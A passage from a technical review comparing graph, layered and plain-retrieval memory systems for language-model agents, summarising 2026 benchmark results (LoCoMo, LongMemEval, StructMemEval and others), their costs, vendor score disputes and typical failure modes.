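Caching also matters within a single task, because the agent rereads its whole context on every call. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), cached reads rose from 13 to 53 percent of total cost as the context grew in one set of recorded runs, and from 30 to 73 percent in another. Moving old text out of the prompt and into a store reduces this cost, but the text after the cut is billed once without the cache discount. Under the rule in *Context Has a Price* (2026), with cached tokens at a tenth of the full price (c = 0.1), removing 20,000 tokens that precede another 60,000 saves the equivalent of 2,000 full-price tokens per call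 and adds a one-time cost of 54,000. The removal breaks even after 27 more calls.

### Getting the links without the model calls

A memory system may get some of the benefit of a graph with much less computation. MemCode has a language model rewrite a conversation as self-contained, dated facts. A small neural network, trained once in advance, then labels each fact with several codes from a fixed set of 1,024. Codes that often appear on the same facts count as related, so a search can move from one fact to another that uses quite different words. Linking facts this way needs no further calls to a language model.

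To test whether a real graph would do better than MemCode, Li and colleagues built HippoRAG 2's graph over the same 5,911 facts from LoCoMo. With up to 40 records retrieved per question, HippoRAG 2 answered 1,200 of the 1,540 questions correctly and MemCode answered 1,203. That difference is noise, since six runs of MemCode ranged from 1,199 to 1,212 correct answers. Building the graph took 12,779 extra model calls, 8.47 million extra tokens and 34 minutes. Each search took 2.86 seconds with HippoRAG 2 and 0.06 seconds with MemCode.

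An embedding search that fetched 40 of the same facts answered about 1,149 questions correctly. The graph answered about 51 more, at roughly 166,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. Fetching 20 facts by embedding and 20 by keyword, which needs no graph, answered about 1,182 correctly, only 18 fewer than the graph.

*EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model for construction or retrieval. It keeps every message unchanged and uses ordinary language-processing software to find the names and keywords in it. The messages are nodes in a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join any number of nodes. An edge joins all the messages from the same session, from the same month, or with the same name or keyword.

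EdgeMem took 1.8 minutes to process the LoCoMo conversations this way on a desktop processor. The six other systems took from 17 minutes (MemGAS) to 10.1 hours (A-Mem). EdgeMem also read about 1,000 tokens per question, while CompassMem, the system closest to it in accuracy, read 41,348. When all seven systems used the same answering prompt, EdgeMem scored 61.0 under strict grading and CompassMem 58.7. With each system's own prompt, the two were statistically tied.

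A keyword search over single messages scored 49.7 in the same set-up. Adding the session edges raised this to 58.2, the shared names and keywords to 60.4, and the dates to 61.0. This is a large gain from structure that takes almost no resources to build. EdgeMem would still have trouble with the question about Norcem because, like plain retrieval, it does not go from Atlas to its leader.

### Replacing a prompt that keeps growing

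Graph memory saves the most when the alternative is to put everything the agent has learned into every prompt. In *Decoupling Memory from Context*, Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026) compare their system, GraphMemory, with ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which collects lessons from finished tasks in a playbook and includes the whole playbook in every prompt. If every task adds 100 tokens, the playbook has 50,000 tokens after 500 tasks. By then the model has read about 12.5 million playbook tokens, because the total read grows with the square of the number of tasks.

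GraphMemory stores each lesson as a node. A model reads a list of short titles and chooses up to six lessons, and the software follows edges from those lessons to related ones. It prefers edges that have helped before and stops at 12 lessons or 2,500 tokens. Over 500 tasks, this limit would keep the total for retrieved lessons below 1.25 million tokens, not counting the list of titles. The table shows results on two financial tests, with GraphMemory first and ACE second.

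| Test and model | Accuracy (%) | Construction tokens (millions) | Test tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 / 85 | 20 / 131 | 1.4 / 18 |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 84 / 83 | 8 / 42 | 0.6 / 4 |
| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 / 78 | 57 / 327 | 9 / 42 |

GraphMemory used 81 to 85 percent fewer tokens for construction and 79 to 92 percent fewer during testing. With Claude on FORMULA, the estimated cost of construction fell from $157.20 to $24.00. GraphMemory took about 1.8 times as long per test question because choosing the lessons takes an extra model call. It did not improve accuracy on FINER, because Claude already scored 75 percent without any lessons.

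The token counts overstate how much money GraphMemory would save during the test. ACE's playbook no longer changes then, so most of its 18 million tokens would qualify for a caching discount. At a tenth of the price, they would cost about as much as 1.8 million ordinary tokens, close to GraphMemory's 1.4 million. The saving during construction is more likely to hold, because ACE may revise its playbook after each task, and every revision invalidates part of the cache.

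The researchers did not compare GraphMemory with a similarity search over the same lessons. Such a search would keep the prompt just as short, so the token savings come from limiting the retrieved text and are not evidence that the graph itself helps.

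## Structured memory compared with plain retrieval

Structured memory takes far more computation to build than a search index, so it is worth using only if it produces better answers. Companies that sell memory systems report that it does, but most independent tests against a well-built plain retrieval system find no improvement.

### Developers' own scores

On LoCoMo, Mem0's graph variant answered 68.4 percent of questions correctly, against 66.9 percent for the plain list of facts, which Chhikara and colleagues report as a relative gain of 2 percent. The graph variant put about twice as many tokens in the prompt (3,616 against 1,764) and took about three times as long to search. Giving the model the whole conversation did better than both versions, with 72.9 percent correct.

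Plain retrieval scored at most 61.0 percent in the same test, but this was a weak version that used embedding search alone and fetched no more than two chunks. The limit was set because a third chunk would have brought nearly the whole conversation into the prompt, which is true of the largest chunks tested, at 8,192 tokens. But the best-scoring version used 256-token chunks, so the model received about 512 tokens, a seventh of what the graph variant supplied.

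The graph did not help with multi-hop questions, the kind it should suit best. It scored 47.2 on them in the published breakdown, against 51.2 for the plain list. The breakdown's labels seem to be mixed up, because the overall scores can be reproduced only if the "open-domain" group has 841 of the 1,540 questions, which is the size of LoCoMo's single-record group. With the labels corrected, the graph scored two or three points higher than the plain list on single-record questions and questions about time, but still lower on multi-hop questions, at 65.7 against 67.1.

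In Zep's main result, published in January 2025, GPT-4o was 11 points more accurate on LongMemEval with Zep's graph than with the full history. That figure is inferred from *post-graph-rag* (2026), which reports a newer graph system's margins over both. Zep's paper did not test plain retrieval. Emergence AI's *Emergence is The *New* New State of the Art in Agent Memory* later reported that a simple retrieval method scored 82.4 percent on the same test, matching GPT-4o's score in the "oracle" condition, where the model reads only the relevant sessions.

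The newer graph system beat Zep by 22.8 points, and an ablation shows that much of its strength comes from storing dates. With the graph, questions and graders held fixed, giving the reader model each fact's period of validity added 38.4 points on questions about time and 16.3 on questions about updated facts. These gains are not evidence that the links between facts help.

Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) argues for unstructured memory. Letta put each LoCoMo conversation in an ordinary file and gave a GPT-4o mini agent tools for searching it by meaning and by exact text. The agent had to search first and could keep searching until it was ready to answer. It scored 74.0 percent, compared with the 68.5 percent that Mem0 had reported for its graph variant. Since Letta's software embeds the files automatically, this amounts to plain retrieval in which the model chooses how many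 searches to run. Letta did not rerun Mem0, so different prompts or grading may explain part of the gap.

### Why these scores are hard to compare

Zep has had at least four scores on LoCoMo:

| Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|
| 61.6 | A table reprinted in *EnSIMem* (2026), which had taken it from earlier work |
| 66.0 | Chhikara and colleagues, testing a competitor |
| 75.1 | Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, a reply to Mem0 |
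| 94.7 | Zep's *Agent memory built for production*, its current sales page |

In its reply, Zep accused Mem0 of setting up Zep's product wrongly. Mem0 had registered both speakers as the user, which may have made Zep's software treat them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 had also written the dates into the messages and left Zep's date field empty. Zep had to correct its own first published score because of a mistake it had made. Letta has a similar complaint about the MemGPT scores in Mem0's paper, although the paper's wording suggests that Mem0 reused published scores rather than running MemGPT itself.

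Zep and Mem0 now both report scores above 90. Zep's page lists Mem0 at 91.6 on LoCoMo, and Mem0 reports 92.5 for itself, up from 66.9 in 2025. Better memory, stronger reader models and longer prompts could all have contributed to the increase. By Zep's count, Mem0 now supplies 6,956 tokens per question, four times as many as in 2025 and more than a quarter of an average LoCoMo conversation. Mem0 objects to tests that let a system put 50,000 tokens of memory into every prompt, because few products could afford that.

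Even the score of the full-history baseline, which uses no memory system, varies from 72.9 percent in Mem0's paper to 82.5 in the table that *EnSIMem* reprints. The best result for structured memory is in the same table. Microsoft's Memora, which finds detailed records through short abstractions and cues, scored 86.3 percent, ahead of both the full history and plain retrieval (63.3). Plain retrieval has scored much higher elsewhere, so its low score here probably reflects a weak set-up.

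Outsiders cannot always check such claims. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that Zep needed several hours to build its graph for LoCoMo and had not finished building the one for LongMemEval after two days. As the graph grows, Zep has more existing facts to check each new message against.

### Eleven systems against a two-round search

In *Memory Tax*, He and colleagues ran every system themselves, with the same embedding model, answering prompts and grader. They tested three layered memories (MemoryOS, LightMem and OpenViking), three graph memories (HippoRAG 2, PlugMem and MAGMA) and three flat stores (SimpleMem, MemOS and A-Mem, whose search does not follow its links). They also tested Mem-T and Memory-R2, which use models trained by trial and error to manage a memory.

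The evaluation used two tests besides LongMemEval. PersonaMem-v2 has multiple-choice questions about which reply suits a user's unstated preferences. MINT-Eval has questions about histories full of similar, changing items, such as successive versions of a software project. The models were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Luna, the strongest of the three.

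| Method | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| Plain retrieval, one round | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Whole history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| MemoryOS (layered) | 80.0 | 43.0 | 33.2 |
| LightMem (layered) | 77.0 | 45.9 | 25.2 |
| OpenViking (layered) | 63.0 | 38.2 | 24.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 (graph) | 81.0 | 45.3 | 27.8 |
| MAGMA (graph) | 76.0 | 40.6 | 29.5 |
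| PlugMem (graph) | 70.0 | 39.8 | 37.8 |

The six layered and graph systems were each tested with three models on three tests, and 4 of the 54 resulting scores beat two-round plain retrieval. MemoryOS beat it by 0.9 points and LightMem by 0.2, both on PersonaMem-v2 with the smallest model. PlugMem beat it on MINT-Eval, by 0.1 points with Qwen3.6-27B and 3.3 with Luna. The five flat and trained systems beat it in 5 of 45 comparisons.

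Part of two-round retrieval's advantage comes from the second search, which let the model issue a follow-up query. Most of the memory systems searched only once. Against one-round retrieval, the layered and graph systems won 9 of 54 comparisons, and HippoRAG 2 came within a point of one-round retrieval on LongMemEval. A designer can also add a second round to a graph system, as GOAL-MEM's goal-driven search did for GraphRAG.

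He and colleagues had each system show the model the same share of its store, because a "record" can be one sentence or a whole session. This usually meant fetching more records than a system's default. Fetching ten records instead of five raised HippoRAG 2's score from 68.2 to 78.2 percent on LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B. Because the stores differ in size, the systems still showed the model different amounts of text. With Luna on LongMemEval, two-round retrieval showed the model about 3,400 tokens of history per question, compared with about 340 for LightMem, whose store is very small, about 1,500 for HippoRAG 2 and about 6,300 for MAGMA. Short prompts may therefore explain some of LightMem's and HippoRAG 2's deficit, but not MAGMA's.

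The Luna run also used only 100 of the 500 LongMemEval questions, so the nine-point gap between two-round retrieval and HippoRAG 2 is a difference of nine questions. On all 500 questions, with Qwen3.6-27B, the gap was 3.2 points.

Structured memory again used far more tokens and time. Two-round retrieval used 0.65 million tokens to index the 100 histories and answer the questions, while HippoRAG 2 used 80 million. With calls run one at a time, building the memory took about 7 minutes for plain retrieval, 11.6 hours for HippoRAG 2 and 103 hours for MAGMA.

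He et al. also note that their eleven systems are a sample of a fast-moving field and that more tuning might improve some of them. They did not test a model stronger than Luna at low effort. All the histories were in English and fixed in advance, so the results may not carry over to an agent that stores new records between questions.

### How building a memory loses answers

Each memory system still answered some questions that one-round retrieval missed, which He and colleagues call the memory benefit. The memory tax is the set of questions that one-round retrieval got right and the memory system got wrong.

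When PlugMem stores a conversation, its model writes notes that combine facts, which can either help or cause errors. Asked for the average age of the user, the user's parents and the user's grandparents, PlugMem answered correctly from a note that had gathered all five ages from three sessions, while plain retrieval had found only the parents' ages. Asked how many weeks ago the user went to a festival, it answered six instead of three, because a note had counted the same three weeks twice and the reader model received the note without the original message.

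Some evidence is lost when a memory store is built. The researchers sampled 500 passages from the original histories and had people look for the same information in each store. MemoryOS had preserved 98.4 percent of them in full, PlugMem 79.6 percent and Memory-R2 72.6 percent. In one case, a user had written that 500 points at a supermarket earned a $5 discount. Memory-R2 stored the points but not the dollar amount, then gave the discount as $1. Losses were heavier for preferences, which people often mention in passing. OpenViking's store had a record for only 52.8 percent of the messages needed for PersonaMem-v2.

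Other evidence stays in the store but becomes harder to find. To distinguish this problem from lost evidence, He and colleagues gave the reader model the right records directly. MAGMA and LightMem then scored nearly as well as with the original messages, and far better than with their own search, so the information was in the store. When the researchers repeated each search until it had found everything, the memory systems found less in the first round than plain retrieval did. Some stores had split one message into several records, and the search found only a few of them. Others had placed a fact in a long profile, or reworded it so much that it no longer resembled the question.

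The third problem is that results depend on the model. He and colleagues built each memory with each of the three models, then answered from each version with all three. With plain retrieval, only the answering model can change the score. Many memory systems' scores varied noticeably with the model that built the memory, and they also dropped more than plain retrieval's when a weaker model answered.

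The tests leave structured memory little room to help. He and colleagues tried a crude search on 15 memory benchmarks. It takes the two rarest words in the question and fills the prompt with chunks that contain them, choosing at random among equal matches. This search scored 58.8 percent on LoCoMo and 46.2 percent on LongMemEval, where full plain retrieval scored 75.3 and 77.6. When a word search finds about half the answers, few questions remain that only a graph could answer, and any detail lost in building the memory lowers the score. Yet the harder tests did not consistently favour structure either. On MINT-Eval, PlugMem was the only graph or layered system to score higher than two-round retrieval.

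### Searching the source as well

He and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the original history and search it alongside the memory, ranking both sets of results together. This raised all three systems they tried, here with Qwen3.6-27B:

| System | LongMemEval, memory alone | With source | PersonaMem-v2, memory alone | With source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 73.6 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| MemoryOS | 73.4 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
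| Mem-T | 75.0 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 49.0 |
| Two-round plain retrieval | 81.4 | – | 48.7 | – |

SimpleMem's gain on LongMemEval is the largest, but it finished only 1.4 points, or seven questions, above two-round plain retrieval. The strongest evidence for combining structured memory with plain retrieval comes from MemoryOS on PersonaMem-v2, which finished 4.3 points ahead. There, layered memory seems to have added something that searching the raw history could not, perhaps because a user profile helps when the user never stated a preference outright. The researchers did not test the combination with graph memory.

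They also stored past questions with the evidence that had answered them, so later searches could reuse it. This added 0.1 to 3.6 points on PersonaMem-v2.

### Learning from past tasks

Structured memory did better than plain retrieval when the memory held an agent's experience of earlier tasks. He et al. had an agent running on Qwen3.5-4B collect records from training tasks, then froze the memory and tested the agent on new tasks. Plain retrieval put the full transcripts of the two most similar past tasks into the prompt. G-Memory is a three-level graph that links general insights to past tasks and condensed transcripts. Memp has no graph and turns past transcripts into step-by-step instructions.

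| Test | No memory | Plain retrieval | G-Memory | Memp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| AppWorld (phone-style apps) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |

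G-Memory beat plain retrieval on four of the six tests and tied on another. Most of the margins were under two points, and on the two web tests the agent did better with no memory. The exception was customer service, where G-Memory led by nine tasks out of 100 and used only 8 percent more tokens. That result needs replication because it comes from a single small model. ReasoningBank and SkillPro, which distil past runs into strategies and skills, each beat plain retrieval on one test.

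### The search method matters more than the store

Several of these comparisons depend on how good the plain retrieval is. Yuan and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo with every combination of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them. They stored raw chunks, facts extracted in the style of Mem0, or summaries in the style of MemGPT, and searched each store by embedding, by keyword, or by a hybrid of the two. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 percent depending on the search method. Changing how memories were written moved it by only 3 to 8 points, and raw chunks did as well as or better than the facts and summaries.

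None of those stores was a graph, but He and colleagues' checks on their own baseline support the same conclusion. On LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B, one-round retrieval scored 68.2 percent with keywords alone, 72.6 with embeddings alone and 77.6 with both plus a reranker. HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph, scored 78.2, a gain of 5.6 points over embedding search but only 0.6 over the combined search. Swapping in other embedding models and rerankers changed the combined search's score by three points or less.

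*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports the same effect on scientific papers. The researchers loaded 81 papers on AI memory into each system and asked 66 questions, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. With its default settings, Graphiti, the software behind Zep's graph, scored 8.04 and plain retrieval scored 7.22. But Graphiti returned whole papers, about 2.6 million characters per question, while plain retrieval returned 21,000. The researchers then limited the retrieved text to about 30,000 characters and switched off Graphiti's full papers, leaving only the facts and entity descriptions from its graph. Graphiti then scored 5.27 and plain retrieval 7.25, although Graphiti still returned nearly twice as much text. The 95 percent confidence interval for this gap is 1.2 to 2.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

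This test was unusual for Graphiti, which is designed for short messages, because each paper was about 20,000 tokens long. The capped version also had no source text, so the test shows that a graph of extracted facts is a poor substitute for the papers, but not that a graph would be useless for finding passages in them. On 80 papers about Transformers, the design behind today's language models, the same capped version did much better, scoring 7.87 against 8.02 for plain retrieval.

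The researchers ran the three strongest systems on a larger set of 252 Transformer papers, which are full of distinctive names for models and methods. With embedding search and about 50,000 characters, the two systems that extract facts were slightly ahead of plain retrieval, which scored 8.72. Mem0 scored 8.95, and Theoria, the researchers' own layered system, scored 8.96. Adding keyword search brought all three to between 9.21 and 9.24. For example, one question depended on a claim that a method called Kimi Linear was six times faster. Embedding search missed the passage because many papers make similar claims, but keyword search found the name, and plain retrieval's score on that question rose from 5 to 10. Theoria took about ten hours and $30 of model calls to build its store, while plain retrieval took a minute and a half.

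The grader can only reliably distinguish scores about a point or more apart. It agreed with blinded human judges on 77 percent of pairs when the researchers counted gaps of up to a point as ties, so the differences of 0.2 or 0.3 above mean little. Still, the systems seem to succeed on different questions. Choosing the best of the three keyword-assisted systems for each question after the fact would have scored 9.68. Some of that gain is luck, because picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. A rule that chose a system by question difficulty gained nothing.

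### Where a graph came out ahead

*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) found an advantage for a graph memory on questions that join facts from different parts of a person's life. The benchmark has 150 questions about 100 conversations written for five fictional people, each with five areas of life such as work and family. GPT-4o answered using the whole conversation history, Mem0, or Engrama, a graph memory that Acuña built. Scores run from 0 to 1.

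| Question type | Whole history | Engrama | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area of life | 0.734 | 0.600 | 0.285 |
| Joining several areas | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.527 |
| Time, across areas | 0.390 | 0.323 | 0.236 |
| False premises | 0.975 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Drawing a conclusion | 0.331 | 0.296 | 0.226 |
| Overall | 0.619 | 0.537 | 0.481 |

The graph's lead on questions that join areas is 0.024 across 30 questions, which is less than one question. Little of that lead seems to come from the graph itself. Engrama also has a component that puts the retrieved evidence into the form the question asks for, such as a date or a name. Without that component, the score on these questions fell to 0.603, below the score for the whole history, while the overall score rose slightly.

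The graph was worse than both alternatives at refusing questions with false premises. Acuña suggests that following links brings up facts that look relevant to an event that never happened. In the Norcem example, a user might ask when Tomas moved Atlas to a new supplier, which he never did, and get a fluent answer assembled from facts about Tomas, Atlas and Norcem.

Engrama's practical advantage was price. Answering all 150 questions cost $0.67, not counting the cost of building the graph, compared with $3.33 when the model was given the whole history. But the histories were short. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $3.33 pays for at most about 9,000 tokens per question, which a current model can read easily. Acuña did not test plain retrieval over the raw conversations, so we can't tell whether searching for each area separately would have connected the facts just as well.

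## Which tasks gain from structure

Plain retrieval has done well so far mostly on questions about old conversations, where the answer usually lies in a few messages. Agents also write code, do household tasks and keep accounts, and a memory that suits one of these jobs may suit another badly, but designers rarely check. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems. LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62 percent of the tests the designers had used, and none of the 52 papers also reported results on tasks that an agent has to carry out.

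### Eleven memories on the same tasks

Huang and colleagues then ran 11 kinds of memory themselves and tried to keep everything else the same. All 11 used the same prompts and embedding model, and GPT-4o-mini wrote every memory that needs a language model to write it. Three fairly small models answered the questions: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 26B.

The tests were LoCoMo, MemoryAgentBench, ALFWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks. One part of MemoryAgentBench is a version of LongMemEval with the chats joined into five histories of about 355,000 tokens each. Another has detective puzzles whose solution depends on the whole text. In a third, the agent sees thousands of labelled examples and must label new ones, and in a fourth it sees contradictory facts and must give the latest.

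The table shows the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks with Qwen3-32B. It leaves out three methods, two of which change the model or its prompt instead of keeping a searchable store.

| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Detective puzzles | New examples | Conflicting facts | ALFWorld | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Keyword search | 48.7 | 49.7 | 66.2 | 78.0 | 28.0 | 21.6 | 19.6 |
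| Embedding search | 58.2 | 54.8 | 67.6 | 81.0 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 18.2 |
| One-sentence gist per page | 58.6 | 56.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 45.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 26.9 | 17.6 |
| Summary tree (RAPTOR) | 57.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| Entity graph (LightRAG) | 68.3 | 62.7 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 31.0 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| Distilled strategies (ReasoningBank) | – | – | – | – | – | 32.1 | 17.6 |
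| Whole history | 66.9 | 19.0 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 27.0 | – | – |

The entity graph scored highest on both conversation tests, and not only with this model. On LoCoMo it beat embedding search by 8.7 points with Qwen3-8B, 10.1 with Qwen3-32B and 14.5 with Gemma. It took 29.2 seconds per question, including a share of the time spent building the memory, against 2.6 for embedding search. Answering alone took 21.9 seconds against 2.2. Pasting the whole conversation into the prompt scored 1.4 points less than the graph and took 16.3 seconds. On LongMemEval this failed because the histories are too long for these models, so the software had to cut them.

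The graph scored about ten points below embedding search on the detective puzzles and 18 points below it on the labelled examples. The summary tree did far worse on the examples, scoring 33.0 percent against 81.0 for embedding search. Huang and colleagues do not explain the low score, but a likely cause is that the model needs a few similar past examples with their exact labels, and embedding search returns just those. RAPTOR's search also returns summaries, which take up places in the prompt that could go to original examples, and a summary of fifty examples may well omit the labels. The memory with a gist for each page scored highest here, perhaps because the model reads the gists only to decide which original pages to open.

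Conflicting facts were hard for every memory system in the short version of the test. When the researchers lengthened the text from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, the graph's score rose from 31 to 47 percent. They attribute the gain to the graph having more material for working out which fact is current. The graph's time per question also rose, to more than a minute. Keyword and embedding search stayed under ten seconds, but their scores rose less.

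### When the agent has to act

On both ALFWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard, a simpler memory scored higher and ran faster than the graph. In ALFWorld, the store held 200 records of past attempts, half of them failures. ReasoningBank, which has a model turn each attempt into a reusable strategy, completed 32.1 percent of the tasks and took 716 seconds per task. The graph completed 23.1 percent, hardly more than the agent did with no memory, and took 851 seconds per task. On BigCodeBench-Hard, keyword search beat the graph by 3.4 points in about a sixth of the time.

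That holds for Qwen3-32B, but with the other two models the graph was the best memory on BigCodeBench-Hard. It scored 15.5 percent with Qwen3-8B, against 10.1 for keyword search, and 20.9 percent with Gemma, against 19.6. One task is worth 0.7 points, so several of these gaps amount to only a few tasks. ReasoningBank's lead over keyword search in ALFWorld is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but its lead over embedding search is six tasks out of 134, and Huang and colleagues make no claim about that lead. With all three models, the graph took two to six times as long as the plain searches on the programming tasks.

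They suggest that retrieved text draws the model's attention away from its current situation. Attention here means the weights that set how much each earlier piece of text counts when the model produces the next word. They measured these weights in Qwen3-8B as they raised the number of records fetched by embedding search. On LoCoMo, the share of attention going to the retrieved records rose from 5 to 66 percent, which does no harm because the answer is in those records. In ALFWorld, the share rose from 34 to 44 percent, but there the model has to attend to what is in the room and which actions the game allows.

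The effect of fetching more records fits this account. On LoCoMo, all four methods tested did better with 20 records than with one. In ALFWorld, ReasoningBank lost about seven points when it fetched five records instead of one, and keyword and embedding search fell below the no-memory score.

The measurements are less convincing. In ALFWorld the share of attention on the current situation fell only from 19 to 17 percent, and the researchers measured it in a different model from the one whose success rates they report. There is also a contrary result from He and colleagues, whose small model did much better in ALFWorld with two full transcripts of past tasks in its prompt. The two teams used different models and stores of past attempts, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

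Unlike ALFWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard, MemoryArena requires the agent to rely on notes it took earlier in the same job. Huang and colleagues ran its mathematics and travel-planning tasks as a supplement. Using Qwen3-8B, the agent solved 9 of 40 mathematics tasks with the whole history, 8 with linked notes, 6 with the benchmark's own keyword memory and 3 with the entity graph. On travel planning, it scored between 2.6 and 4.0 percent with every memory. The model was probably too weak for the choice of memory to make a visible difference.

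### Ledgers, family trees and neighbours

Apart from the detective puzzles, most of these tests allow an agent to succeed by finding a few good records. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, wanted tasks where that is impossible, because the answer depends on dozens of messages at once. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, has four kinds:

- Trees: the agent reads remarks about who is related to whom, or who reports to whom, and has to work out relations that nobody stated.
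- States: the user moves from one city to another and perhaps back, and the agent has to know who the neighbours are now.
- Ledgers: several people pay for one another over a long trip, and the agent has to say who owes whom how much after cancelling circular debts.
- Preferences: the agent reads a long record of films, books and games and answers questions such as whether the user likes one genre more than another.

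The main set has 51 scenarios of at least 250 messages each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro running every memory system.

| Memory | States | Trees | Ledgers | Preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, ten passages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| EMem (retrieval over short extracted statements) | 29 | 57 | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
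| Mem0, graph variant | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Mem-agent (the model's own notes) | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |

Plain retrieval was reliable on short scenarios and at first outperformed the memory agents. Its performance fell sharply once the relevant messages no longer fit among the passages it fetched, and fetching 20 passages instead of ten did not solve the problem. In Mem-agent, the model writes and edits a folder of markdown files as messages arrive, with no fixed scheme requiring a graph or a hierarchy.

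Surprisingly, Mem0's graph variant scored the same on trees as the variant that stores a list of statements, even though a family tree is a graph. The graph variant got none of the state questions right. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for organising records, though poor evidence for any particular database.

Shutova and colleagues chose tasks that are easy with the right notes and close to impossible without them, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often a user would run into it. The plain retrieval baseline was also weak, because it used only embedding search and one round. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of letting the model read all the messages, even though 500 messages of ordinary length would fit in a current model's context window many times over. A model might still lose count in a long ledger, but that is an untested guess.

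### Choosing a structure and keeping it

An agent can fail such a task because it never thought of keeping a ledger, or because it kept one badly. To tell these apart, Shutova and colleagues wrote a hint for each scenario explaining how a person would organise notes for it. If the agent succeeds with the hint, its mistake was the choice of structure, and if it still fails, the problem is in maintaining or using the notes.

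Hints improved the results substantially, by more than the difference between Mem0 and Mem-agent. The researchers then read the notes that a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, kept with and without hints.

In one scenario, a user in Bali has neighbours called Franz and Elif, then moves to Montreal and meets Marie. Without a hint, the agent kept a file for each person and marked all three as neighbours. When the user moved, it updated the user's address but not the other files, so it counted all three when asked who the neighbours are. With the hint, it listed neighbours by city in the user's file, and the move required one edit. The Atlas example has the same problem. If Maria's page contains "leads Atlas" and Atlas also has a page, the handover to Tomas requires two edits, and the agent may make only one.

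In the family trees, the common error was recording a relation from one side only. The agent noted that A's mother is B but not that B's child is A, so it later could not get from B to A. A graph database avoids this because software can follow a single stored edge from either end. That should be an advantage over text files, though it did not show in Mem0's scores.

On ledgers, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored zero with or without the hint, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with it but stayed far from perfect. The cause of failure was different here, because the structure and arithmetic were usually right but the agents recorded expenses incorrectly. One agent entered an 18-euro round of drinks twice under different names, merged two separate museum visits, and recorded a 15-euro sandwich that was never mentioned in the conversation. In Minecraft, having software add up the quantities in a goal graph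 removed most of the planning errors, but here the software would be adding up incorrect entries.

One wrong line in a ledger makes the total wrong. If an agent records each payment correctly 99 percent of the time, a ledger of 100 payments is free of errors in only 37 percent of cases (0.99^100). Getting nine in ten of these ledgers right requires 99.9 percent accuracy per payment. Most conversation tests don't show this effect, because one bad record there makes only one answer wrong.

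Newer models did not reliably do better without hints. Using Mem-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 27 percent, GPT-5.5 35 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 50 percent, all below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 59 percent. These were single runs on 51 scenarios, so the order may be partly noise.

### Matching the memory to the question

If different memories suit different tasks, software could keep several and choose among them. Huang and colleagues tried this on LoCoMo with Qwen3-8B. Always using the entity graph scored 64.8 percent, while a selector that always picked a memory that led to a correct answer, whenever one existed, would reach 93 percent. Part of that 93 percent is luck, since ten memories give ten chances to answer each question correctly, but the room for improvement looks large.

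In practice, a selector can use only the question. Predicting the question's type and then using the memory that does best on that type scored 61.3 percent, worse than no selection. Another design used a simple classifier, trained on question embeddings, to estimate separately for each memory how likely it was to answer correctly, then sent the question to the most promising one. This scored 67.1 percent, but the selector had trained on other questions about the same ten conversations. On conversations not used in training, the gain disappeared (64.9 percent against 64.8).

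Choosing a memory for each kind of job is simpler than choosing one for each question, because the operator already knows whether an agent chats or writes code. It gave better results than any single memory across all the tests, but Huang and colleagues picked the winners from the same results they then scored, so they have not tested it independently. Choosing per question has another drawback, which they say little about: the operator has to build every memory in the pool and keep it current, including the expensive graph, even for questions that don't use it.

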